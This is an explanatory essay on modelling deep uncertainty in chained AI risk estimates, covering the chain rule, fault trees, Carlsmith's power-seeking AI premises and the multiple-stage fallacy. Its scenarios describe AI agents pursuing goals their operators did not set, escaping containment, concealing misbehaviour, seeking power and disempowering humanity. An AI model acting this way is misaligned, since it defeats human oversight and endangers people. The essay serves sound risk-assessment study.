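# Representing deep uncertainty in chained AI risk scenarios

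## What a chained AI risk scenario is, and when its uncertainty is deep

A chained AI risk scenario describes a path to a harmful outcome of artificial intelligence as a series of stages, each an event or premise that depends on the earlier ones. An analyst estimates the probability of each stage, assuming all the earlier ones have come about, then multiplies these estimates to get a probability for the whole path. Analysts use this method for outcomes that have never happened, because there are no past cases to count and because a question too large to answer directly may break into smaller ones that people know something about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI is probably the best-known example.

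In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the technique to nuclear and aerospace engineering, particularly the Reactor Safety Study, which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. One of the study's tools was the event tree, which starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and splits at each point where a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail. The engineers put a probability on every split and multiplied the probabilities along each branch to calculate how often the core would melt.

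### An invented chain of three stages

The example that follows is invented, and so are its numbers.

- **A.** Operators give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) wide permissions in critical systems such as power grids and payment networks. Probability: 0.5.
- **B.** Given A, some of those agents pursue goals that their operators did not set. Probability: 0.4.
- **C.** Given A and B, nobody contains those agents before they do severe harm. Probability: 0.1.

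The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%. Out of a thousand possible futures, operators hand out the wide permissions in 500. In 200 of those 500, some agents pursue their own goals, and in 20 of those 200 the defenders fail to stop them in time.

The 0.4 is a conditional probability, the probability of a stage given that the earlier stages have happened. Its symbol is P(B|A), which one reads as "the probability of B given A", and its definition is a ratio:

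P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), where P(A) is greater than zero.

In the thousand futures that is 200 divided by 500. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Now treat "A and B" as a single event and take the same step again with C, and the result is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability alone, so it holds exactly for any three events, however their causes are related. It accounts for dependence between the stages because each stage's probability is conditional on the earlier stages. People sometimes object that multiplying the stages treats them as independent, which would mean that learning of A doesn't change the probability of B. That would be true if the analyst multiplied P(A), P(B) and P(C).

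An analyst can multiply correctly and still get the wrong answer by using the overall probability of B instead of its probability given A. Suppose, in the invented example, that agents with narrow permissions would pursue goals of their own with probability only 0.05. Then the overall probability of B, over futures with and without A, is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225. An analyst who asks an expert "how likely is B?" and forgets to add "if A has happened" may get 0.225 instead of the 0.4 the rule needs, which would lower the product from 2% to about 1.1%.

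### The branches that the chain leaves aside

The example can be drawn as a tree, where a branch is one way events can go at a stage. The tree splits into "yes" and "no" branches at A, and every branch splits the same way at B and again at C, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 endpoints. The chain takes the "yes" branch at all three stages and reaches one of these endpoints.

The three numbers imply a 50% probability of futures without A, 30% of futures with A but without B, 18% of futures in which A and B happen and the defenders succeed, and 2% of the feared path. But the 50% covers four tips and the 30% covers two, and the chain doesn't specify how either is divided among its tips. Specifying the probability of every tip would take seven numbers.

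Some of those other tips are also bad outcomes. Agents with narrow permissions might still pursue goals of their own and do severe harm before anyone stopped them, and agents with wide permissions might faithfully carry out a disastrous order. The 2% is therefore the probability of one path to severe harm. Even if every number used to calculate it is right, it is only a lower bound on the probability of severe harm from AI agents.

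### Chance, ignorance and the shape of the model

Everyone knows the odds of a fair die, but no one can predict the next throw, and no research will change that. Some of this chance variation is present at C in the invented chain, where containment may depend on whether a strange login appears at 3 a.m. or at 10 a.m., when the whole team is at work. The other kind of uncertainty, which specialists call epistemic, comes from lack of knowledge. For example, nobody knows how often containment fails. Research can reduce this kind, at least in principle.

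In policy questions, chance is usually a smaller problem than lack of knowledge. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel quote the policy analyst Edward Quade, who in 1989 called chance variation "among the least of our worries" compared with human factors and states of the world whose probability distributions nobody knows. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic too, and gives several reasons. There is little history to draw on. Outside researchers often cannot get access to a model's weights, the fitted numbers that determine what it does. Developers do not design a model part by part; an optimisation process fits billions or trillions of variables to data, so even the developer has no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. Laboratory tests give limited assurance about what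 the same model will do elsewhere, which is the question at stage B. Touzet and colleagues expect this ignorance to last for as long as developers build models this way.

Evidence about such a stage can also be poor in more than one way at once. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, distinguishes missing data, measurement error and unreliable sources, and points out that they compound. An analyst estimating B might have results from only a few noisy tests and be unsure how far to trust the people who ran them.

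Lack of knowledge can concern a model's parameters or its structure, and this distinction matters more for chains than any other. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose structure the analyst takes as given. For example, P(C|A,B) might be 0.3 rather than 0.1, which would raise the product to 6%. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which stages, links and outcomes the model should contain. The chain might need a stage for detection between B and C. Or the first signs of B might frighten operators into withdrawing the permissions in A, in which case events loop back and a one-way chain is the wrong model. An analyst can spend months refining the 0.1 without reducing structural uncertainty, and this uncertainty is hard to see in a chain because a stage that nobody thought of doesn't appear in it.

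### Deep uncertainty, tested on the example

The standard definition comes from long-term policy analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND that took global sustainable development as its trial case, speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

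1. the appropriate conceptual models of how the main driving forces relate to one another;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Uncertainty is deep if people are ignorant of, or disagree about, any one of the three. The first two correspond roughly to structural and parameter uncertainty, but parameter uncertainty need not be deep. If everyone accepts the same distribution for a number, their uncertainty about it is ordinary and manageable.

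The invented chain is one model of how AI agents come to do severe harm, and other analysts would draw it differently. One might expect misbehaviour to show early, while it did little harm, and another might expect agents to conceal it until they had something to gain, so their trees would have different stages. They have no settled method for resolving the disagreement. Nuclear engineers could specify and bound the ways in which a reactor fails, but Jackson and colleagues argue that the same is not true of general-purpose AI working in open-ended surroundings. They say that people who study catastrophic AI risk dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters.

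The three stages differ a good deal in how much evidence there is for their probabilities. A depends on what companies and utilities decide to do, and someone could survey them. B has some laboratory evidence, but it is a long way from laboratory results to what happens in the world. Touzet and colleagues insist that measurements of an AI model's capabilities are inputs to a risk model and should not stand in for its output. C has the least evidence, because it depends on how often defenders fail so badly that severe harm follows, and there are few or no such cases from which to estimate a rate. Two sensible people might put C at 0.01 and 0.5. With the other stages unchanged, the first gets a total probability of 0.2% and the second gets 10%.

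The third part of the definition is easy to overlook because it appears in the chain only as the word "severe." Someone who counts a week-long regional blackout as severe will give C a higher probability than someone who has thousands of deaths in mind, so a disagreement about values can look like a disagreement about probability. Even if they agree on a definition and a probability of 2%, they may still disagree about whether the benefits of the agents justify the risk. Touzet and colleagues treat the level of tolerable risk as subjective and leave it to policymakers.

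So the example meets all three parts, though its stages are not equally uncertain. Walker and colleagues describe a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance, with five levels in between, and A is plainly nearer the certain end than C. A later definition by Marchau and others in 2019, which the Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty* page reproduces, adds the external context and the system's boundaries to what experts may not know. It also counts uncertainty that arises from actions people take over time. This fits AI well, because how easily anyone could contain a rogue agent in five years depends on what developers and governments decide to build before then.

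People can always state a probability, if only by noticing which bets they would accept. A Bayesian might therefore object to the second part, arguing that no one can fail to know the distribution. But a probability obtained this way records one person's state of mind. It will not bring someone who holds 0.01 and someone who holds 0.5 closer to agreement, and a reader cannot tell from the number how much evidence supports it.

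### Two analysts who both say 2%

Suppose that one analyst has records of 1,000 comparable deployments of AI agents, 20 of which ended in severe harm. She says 2%. A second analyst has no records and two rival theories. He gives 80% weight to a theory on which the probability of severe harm in any one deployment is 0.1%, and 20% weight to a theory on which it is 9.6%. His average is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 9.6%, which is also 2%. (These figures too are invented.)

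Then one more deployment ends in severe harm. The first analyst now has 21 cases in 1,001, so the estimate rises to 2.1%. This harm was very unlikely under the second analyst's reassuring theory. By Bayes' rule, his weight on the alarming theory rises from 20% to 96%, and his estimate rises to about 9.2%.

The two analysts would also plan differently. Over a hundred future deployments, the first expects about two disasters and would be very surprised by ten. The second expects either hardly any or about ten, with two as the average. For a single bet at fixed stakes, only the 2% matters. But the difference is very important to someone deciding whether to fund research, wait a year, or keep a decision reversible, because the second analyst stands to learn far more than the first.

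In the most extreme case, an analyst has neither records nor theories and writes down 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 because they look reasonable. The running example is such a case, but its 2% looks the same as a 2% based on records or theories.

Researchers disagree about whether such figures do more good than harm. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that under deep uncertainty, methods that rely on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He favours approaches such as robust decision making, which tests strategies against many possible futures instead of one forecast. Touzet and colleagues argue, in effect, that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. Lempert's warning seems to apply most strongly to a 2% estimate given alone, and less to an estimate presented with its reasoning and competing estimates.

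### Who makes these estimates, and for what

Developers model risks to decide what safeguards a system needs and whether to release it. Anthropic, for example, maps actors, attack pathways and harms when it judges whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and it maps threats again when it plans safeguards for deployment. Regulators want estimates they can compare with a standard. In one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues propose, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the modelling, and the regulator compares the results with a level of risk fixed in advance. Forecasters publish probabilities for anyone who has to plan, and their work can also appear in developers' own documents.

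Part of this is now a written commitment in the European Union. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still carries the version of 10 July 2025. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new text.

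The relevant demands apply to the most advanced models, according to the English text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Under Measure 3.3, signatories undertake to model each systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk specific to such models) with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, building on scenarios developed under Measure 2.2. Under Measure 3.4, they estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution or as a verbal score such as "moderate", so a company can comply without writing a chain of percentages. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for the limits of the assessment, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Companies may use ranges or distributions for the dates when they expect to reach higher risk tiers, and may draw on surveys and aggregate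 forecasts, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

Measure 3.3 does not name a method, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. This gap has some practical importance now that the AI Office can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). For biological risks, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* already finds providers' evaluations hard to compare, because each company chooses its own methods, baselines and reporting format.

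## Writing the chain of stages

### Fix the end event and the date

The analyst should write the last stage first, because the other stages are there only to lead to it. The last stage needs a threshold and a deadline, so that people who disagreed about its probability can agree, once the deadline has passed, on whether it happened. "AI agents do severe harm" has neither. In the running example, the last stage could be worded as follows (the wording is invented, like the numbers): "By the end of 2035, AI agents pursuing goals that their operators did not set have caused at least 1,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage within a single year."

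Aviation has worked with end events like this for decades. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, cites a US rule requiring that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Murray and colleagues want AI risk estimates to end in similar claims, such as a stated probability that cyberattacks will cause more than a stated sum in damage in a year.

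The deadline matters for the earlier stages too. B and C have about eight years to happen if operators grant the wide permissions of stage A in 2027, but only about one if they grant them in 2034. An estimate of B therefore depends on when A is likely to happen as well as whether it will. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) chose 2070 as his deadline to keep in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see his claims confirmed or refuted. He adds that a later date would raise his estimate.

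Carlsmith admits that his premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market and encourages others to tighten them, but he warns that overly precise versions can artificially narrow the range of scenarios. The invented threshold above does this, since it would exclude a disaster with 900 deaths and $90 billion of damage. An easy way around this is to give a separate probability for each of two or three thresholds.

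### Work forwards from a trigger or backwards from the harm

An event tree, like those in the Reactor Safety Study, starts from a trigger and works forwards. In the running example, the trigger would be operators granting wide permissions. The method suits a company that knows what it is about to release and in what order its safeguards would act. It can reveal harms that nobody had in mind at the start, but it will miss any harm that begins with a different trigger.

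A fault tree works backwards from the harm, which engineers call the top event. Below it, the analyst writes the events that could cause it, then the causes of those events, and so on. Logic gates connect the layers. With an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen, while with an OR gate, any one of them is enough.

Suppose that an attacker can get into a company's network by tricking an employee, which works with probability 0.3, or through a software flaw, which works with probability 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) If the attacker tries both and the two attempts are independent, the OR gate gives the probability that at least one succeeds:

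1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44

Adding the two numbers would give 0.5, which double-counts the cases where both succeed. If the attacker needed both, the AND gate would give 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Murray and colleagues also use a gate they call CHOICE, for cases where trying one route rules out the other. An attacker who picks the employee 60% of the time and the flaw 40% of the time gets in with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26. So the same two estimates can give 0.44, 0.26 or 0.06, depending on the gate.

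Fault trees also show which combinations of events are enough to cause the harm. Engineers call a combination with no unnecessary events a minimal cut set. In the running example, A, B and C form one, so preventing any of the three blocks that path. If an analyst adds a second path, in which agents faithfully carry out a disastrous order, the tree has a second cut set, and a safeguard against agents with their own goals would not block that path.

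No single rule settles whether to work forward from triggers or backward from the hazard. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the hazard analysis method STPA to AI, and reports that STPA's developers now suggest working from the hazard down to its causes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) works in both directions, which seems safest when there is time. If the backward search finds a cause that the forward search missed, the analyst probably started from too few triggers.

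If colleagues agree on the end event and the gates before anyone sees a total, it is harder for them to reject the method because they dislike the answer. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that the agency once calculated an unacceptably low probability of mission success. The result discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis, and it relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the industry's regulator, became the leading technical source.

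Engineers usually build fault trees from parts whose failure rates they know or can model, such as the transformers and breakers in a power grid. A neural network has no such parts. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modern AI to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A fault tree for AI therefore has to rely more on events and conditions in the world, such as a decision to deploy or a safeguard that fails.

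### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built such a tree. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They assume that it would come from a "seed AI", which people build and which then improves itself over and over. They give six conditions, all of which must hold:

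- Superintelligence can arise in this way at all.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so that the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Since AND gates join all six, one could write them as a chain of six stages. A fault tree adds the layers beneath those stages. People could create a seed AI by a new design OR by emulating a whole human brain OR in some other way. Emulation requires scanning a brain AND translating the scan into a digital form AND running the simulation. New designs divide into four routes, one of which is again a catch-all for anything not listed. The AI systems that companies have built since 2016 are new designs, and nobody has emulated a whole human brain. The stage "people create a seed AI" therefore covers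 several possible histories, and a safeguard may work in only some of them. For example, Barrett and Baum suggest that boards reviewing risky research might restrain a large dedicated project more easily than an AI that emerged from networks already in use.

Barrett and Baum also marked where they didn't know which gate to draw. Designers might build safety measures into the seed AI before launch, or they might steer its goals while it improves itself. If either kind of measure would be enough to make the goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, so the gate is an AND. If safety needs both kinds, one failure is enough to make the goals unsafe, so the gate is an OR. Barrett and Baum label this gate "AND/OR?" and use the same label for the gate joining the four measures they list within the seed AI.

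Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four measures fails with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that the built-in protection fails is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%, under an AND gate and 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, under an OR gate. The estimates for the individual measures are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from structural uncertainty. Barrett and Baum propose running the model with each combination of gates, perhaps assigning a probability to each. Equal weights would give 50%, which is far from the answer under either structure, so a careful analyst would also report the 6% and the 94%.

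They assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The tree is still useful for showing what an estimate would have to cover. They also deliberately left "major global catastrophe" undefined, and a forecaster would need a definition.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Once the structure is set, the wording of each stage should include its condition. In the running example, B should read: "Given that operators have granted AI agents wide permissions by the deadline, some of those agents pursue goals that their operators did not set." The sentence is clumsy, but an expert who sees only the second half may answer a different question.

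Carlsmith handles this by putting a condition after each premise, so the fourth is marked "(1)–(3)". He is writing about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans using models of the world, and those models are good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The table gives his premises, shortened, with the running product after each step.

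| By 2070, given the premises above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
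| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here roughly means an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%.

His reasons for the numbers vary greatly in strength. The 65% for premise 1 draws on forecasting research at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he then worked, and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. On premise 2, he thinks planning and strategic awareness would be useful for many tasks, but leaves 20% for a world that relies on collections of specialised systems instead. He finds premise 3, which compares two difficulties, hard to think about. He is unsure how hard it will be to make a system safe in the conditions it meets, and how often an unsafe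 one will look good enough to release. He says he hasn't thought very much about premise 6.

Premise 4 shows how conditions change an estimate. It concerns power-seeking AI causing a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith reckons is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That might seem remote on its own, but the estimate assumes that APS systems are feasible, that people have strong reasons to build them, and that dangerous ones are much easier to make than safe ones. Under those assumptions, Carlsmith thinks the probability "goes up a lot", and he puts it at 65%. Most of the remaining 35% comes from his expectation that smaller accidents would come first, that people might respond to them, and that companies and governments would have good reason to avoid losses on this scale.

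There is another example in the appendix, where he rewrites the argument with three premises. The rewritten version leaves out incentives, and the probability of old premise 3 drops from 40% to 35%. He explains that without strong incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. The two figures together imply a third. If incentives are strong in 80% of the futures where APS systems are feasible, and the premise has probability 40% in those, then

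0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × x = 35%, so x = 15%.

He would need to give the premise a probability of about 15% in futures without strong incentives. Analysts can use this kind of calculation to check their own conditions. If that probability had been below zero or above 100%, the two estimates could not both have been right.

The 5% covers only futures in which all six premises are true. Carlsmith says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't strictly fit them. His low guesses for every premise multiply to about 1% and his high guesses to about 40%, and he asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. Reviewers of the report later gave their own figures for the same premises, and some critics object to dividing the argument into so many steps.

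In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note has no new figures for the premises, so readers can't see what changed. But raising premises 1 and 2 alone, even to certainty, would lift the product only to 9.9%. If the new total was still a product of the six premises, with nothing added for other scenarios, he must have raised at least one of the last four.

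### Attacks that happen many times a year

Humanity can permanently lose power only once, so Carlsmith's chain has no place for a frequency. Criminals who use AI to break into computer networks may try thousands of times a year, and for them a single probability of "an attack" is almost meaningless. Murray and colleagues designed their method mainly around this kind of misuse. They define risk as a product of three quantities:

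risk per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The chain of stages supplies only the middle term. For misuse, they split the first term further, into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI might affect these differently. It could lead new people to try and let existing attackers work faster.

In an example with invented numbers, 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, for a total of 1,000. Each attempt has four steps, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.25, so it succeeds with probability 0.01. On average ten attacks succeed each year, and at $2 million each the expected damage is $20 million a year. An AI tool then doubles the number of attempts and raises the probability of the third step from 0.2 to 0.4. The expected damage becomes 2,000 × 0.02 × $2 million, or $80 million a year. The risk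 has quadrupled, but an analyst who looked only at the chain would find that it had doubled.

The $60 million difference is the part due to the tool. To isolate it, Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI, for which they can draw on crime statistics and past incidents. They acknowledge that loss of control has no such baseline, which is one reason a chain like Carlsmith's is harder to check against records.

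The team also needs a way to choose which attacks to model. They describe each scenario by its actor, its target and its vector, meaning the type of attack. Actors range from amateur hackers to the most capable states, on a five-level scale developed at RAND. Targets come from official lists of critical sectors such as health care and finance, and vectors come from research on real incidents. These lists give 560 combinations, too many to model in detail. The team first removes implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favours types of attack that have been common in the past. They then pick the remaining scenarios where AI could make the largest difference, by improving an attacker's skill, increasing the number of attacks, or making a new kind of attack possible.

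Murray and colleagues recognise that choosing this way favours familiar scenarios, and that an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program might never be included. They think this is acceptable because they are estimating risk over the next twelve months. That reason weakens over longer periods, and would hardly justify the choice for a chain that runs to 2070. They also treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the probability of success, a simplification, since they expect easier attacks to attract more people. They then run a simulation to turn ranges for all these quantities into a range for the total.

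### Stop dividing when the evidence runs out

An analyst can always divide a stage further. Stage C of the running example, in which nobody contains the agents in time, could happen because nobody notices them or because somebody notices and can't stop them. Suppose that the first has probability 0.04, and that once somebody has noticed, the attempt to stop them fails with probability 0.0625. Then

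P(C|A,B) = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10

which is the same 0.1 as before. The division is worthwhile if there are drills that record how often staff notice a misbehaving agent, and how often they manage to shut one down afterwards. Without such records, the analyst has replaced one guess with two. The 0.0625 looks as though somebody measured it, and nobody did.

Murray and colleagues describe three ways that dividing the chain into smaller steps can help when there is evidence for those steps. Each step is easier to estimate because the expert has fewer things to keep in mind at once. The model shows which step holds attackers back most, and so where a safeguard would do most good. A narrow step may also match a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, where a broad one would not.

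The drawbacks of dividing a scenario into narrow steps are less obvious. An expert who estimates whether a state-backed group will break into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such groups succeed, by whatever route. If the analyst splits the break-in into named routes, the estimate leaves out any route that nobody named. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms behind the same narrow step. If one assumes a stolen password and another a software flaw, their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen. Time is another drawback, since Murray and colleagues found that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

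Their rule is to keep splitting the scenario until an expert could estimate each step and the model captures each way AI might have an effect. They leave out any step that an attack could succeed without. Adding a step such as "the attackers first test their program on a copy of the network", with a probability of 0.5, would halve the product of the probabilities, even though attackers who skip the test may still succeed. They also leave out a step if its failure would repeat a failure already counted, and they avoid steps whose outcomes would send the attack down different paths. They stop splitting early where there are data on how often something happens but none on how it comes about.

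Jackson and colleagues describe a trade-off that emerged from a workshop of 22 experts on the same problem. Finer models can represent subtler dependencies, but they need more data and stronger assumptions about structure. Participants doubted that the available evidence justifies the extra complexity, because in many areas the evidence is sparse, noisy or biased. More detail can then create a false sense of accuracy and make the result very sensitive to poorly supported assumptions.

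The amount of checking also grows faster than the number of parameters. The analyst ought to consider whether the parameters in each pair are related, and n parameters make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Jackson and colleagues give the examples of five parameters, which make 10 pairs, and ten parameters, which make 45. The running example has three pairs, and Carlsmith's argument has 15. A model with thirty parameters would have 435 pairs, and probably no one would think carefully about each.

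How finely to divide the chain also depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between two safeguards needs a model that includes the steps the safeguards act on, even if the estimates are rough. Someone who only has to judge whether the total exceeds a limit may be better off with fewer, broader stages. The precision of the numbers should also match the evidence. Where there is little or no history, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands, for example a factor of ten wide. An assessor might then put stage C at "between 1% and 10%", which is easier to defend than 0.0625.

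### Re-dating a chain

A chain goes out of date as its stages happen. If operators grant the wide permissions next year, A is no longer uncertain, and the product in the running example rises from 2% to 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%, with the estimates for B and C unchanged.

The same step applies to the 2021 report. If a reader takes premises 1 and 2 as met, the other four give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0988, or about 9.9%.

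Whether the premises hold is a matter of judgement. Carlsmith says that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise and that he leaned towards including weaker systems. A reader who puts the first premise at 90% and the second at 95%, and keeps his other estimates, gets about 8.4% overall instead of his roughly 5%.

But it is an easy mistake to treat 9.9% as the current probability. The four remaining probabilities are Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, conditional only on the first two premises. They leave out anything else a reader has learned since. Anyone who learns that APS systems are feasible also learns when they became feasible, what sort of systems they are, how they behave in tests, and how companies and governments have reacted. If E stands for all of that, the reader now needs P(3 to 6|1,2,E), but the report provides P(3 to 6|1,2).

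Carlsmith put premise 3 no higher than 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his 40% was an equally weighted average of 50% for futures in which APS systems arrive early and 30% for futures in which they arrive late. A reader who learns that they arrived early should use the 50%, and the product becomes 12.4%. His 65% for premise 4 allowed for the chance that people would respond well to early accidents, so if accidents have happened and the response has been better than he expected, that number should come down. At 45%, with the other three at their 2021 values, the product would be 6.8%.

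An analyst who changes the claims during such a revision has to estimate their probabilities again. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a slightly different set of claims. One precondition on its list is that some AI systems will be aware that they are AI systems and will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for evidence of that in existing systems, which is an advantage of the new division. But the 40% for premise 3 is an estimate for the premise as Carlsmith worded it, so an analyst who adopts the new claims can't reuse it.

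Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and how confident the modeller was. Participants generally agreed that new evidence should prompt a revision, and that revising only on fixed dates is not enough. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a surprising test result or the failure of a core assumption would each be a reason to reopen the estimate. A record like this for the 2021 figures would list the fifty years next to premise 3, so anyone who took premise 1 as met decades early would know to reconsider the 40% before multiplying.

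## Checking whether the division into stages biases the result

An analyst can word every stage carefully and still get a product that is too low, because there are so many stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* that anyone can list stages on the way to almost any outcome, even one that later happens, give each stage a reasonable-looking probability and multiply them into a tiny number.

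His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplied together, these give at most a 1.6% chance of winning. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's estimates for the two remaining stages implied at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

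The article concedes that a low figure in August 2015 may still have been reasonable, but it places the error in the last two stages. Changing only those two probabilities to match the market would have raised Silver's total from 1.6% to 4.7%.

The case is also weaker evidence than it looks. Traders in March knew that Trump had passed four stages, which rivals had dropped out, and how large his wins had been. Silver's 25% should have matched the average market price across all the ways Trump might have got that far, but we can observe the price in only one of them.

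Yudkowsky concludes that people should give up the method, which he calls "a doomed methodology". But he describes several mistakes, and they don't all have the same remedy.

### Three mistakes under one name

One mistake is failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages. Silver knew to condition, but Arbital suggests that imagining a surprising success changes people's minds much less than watching it happen. An expert who is told to assume A may picture today's world with A added, although a world in which A had happened would probably differ in other ways too. How much this matters depends on how far the stages share causes.

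Another is reluctance to give probabilities close to 1. The table shows what happens when someone gives every stage the same fairly high probability.

| Probability given to every stage | 3 stages | 6 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 11% |

If ten stages must all happen and each really has probability 0.9, the outcome happens 35% of the time. But if the right figure for each stage is 0.99 and the expert says 0.9 because 0.99 sounds arrogant, the expert gets 35% when the product should be 90%. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to understating probabilities this way, since they have learned that events people call 90% certain happen less often than that. Yet the market price in March required something like an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90%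 chance that he would then get through the convention.

The same caution raises small probabilities. Suppose the right values for an invented chain are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.02, which multiply to 1.8%. An expert who moves each one towards the middle, to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, gets about 4%. So caution biases the result downwards when most of the stages are nearly certain, but can bias it upwards when one of them is very unlikely, as C is in the running example.

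The remaining mistake is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the convention, and he halved Trump's overall probability to account for it. But Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no fight. A sceptic who wants a low answer also has a motive to keep adding stages like that one.

### How often can the harm skip a stage?

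Skipped stages matter less if the harm could hardly happen without them. Carlsmith's six premises are a good test of this. If AI systems that seek power in unintended ways have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, then somebody was able to build such systems, somebody deployed them, and the damage passed a trillion dollars. The conclusion more or less implies premises 1, 4 and 5, and premise 6 only concerns how bad the result is.

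That leaves premises 2 and 3, on incentives and on the difficulty of making safe systems. In the exchange published as Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith names the exceptions he finds most plausible. People might build dangerous systems without strong incentives, for example out of scientific curiosity. They might also accidentally deploy a system that nobody would have found attractive to deploy. He adds that safety might be easy and people might still get it wrong.

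A line of algebra shows how much such exceptions can matter. The chain's probability equals the probability of the harm multiplied by the share of harmful futures in which all the premises are true, so

P(harm) = P(chain) / P(all premises true | harm).

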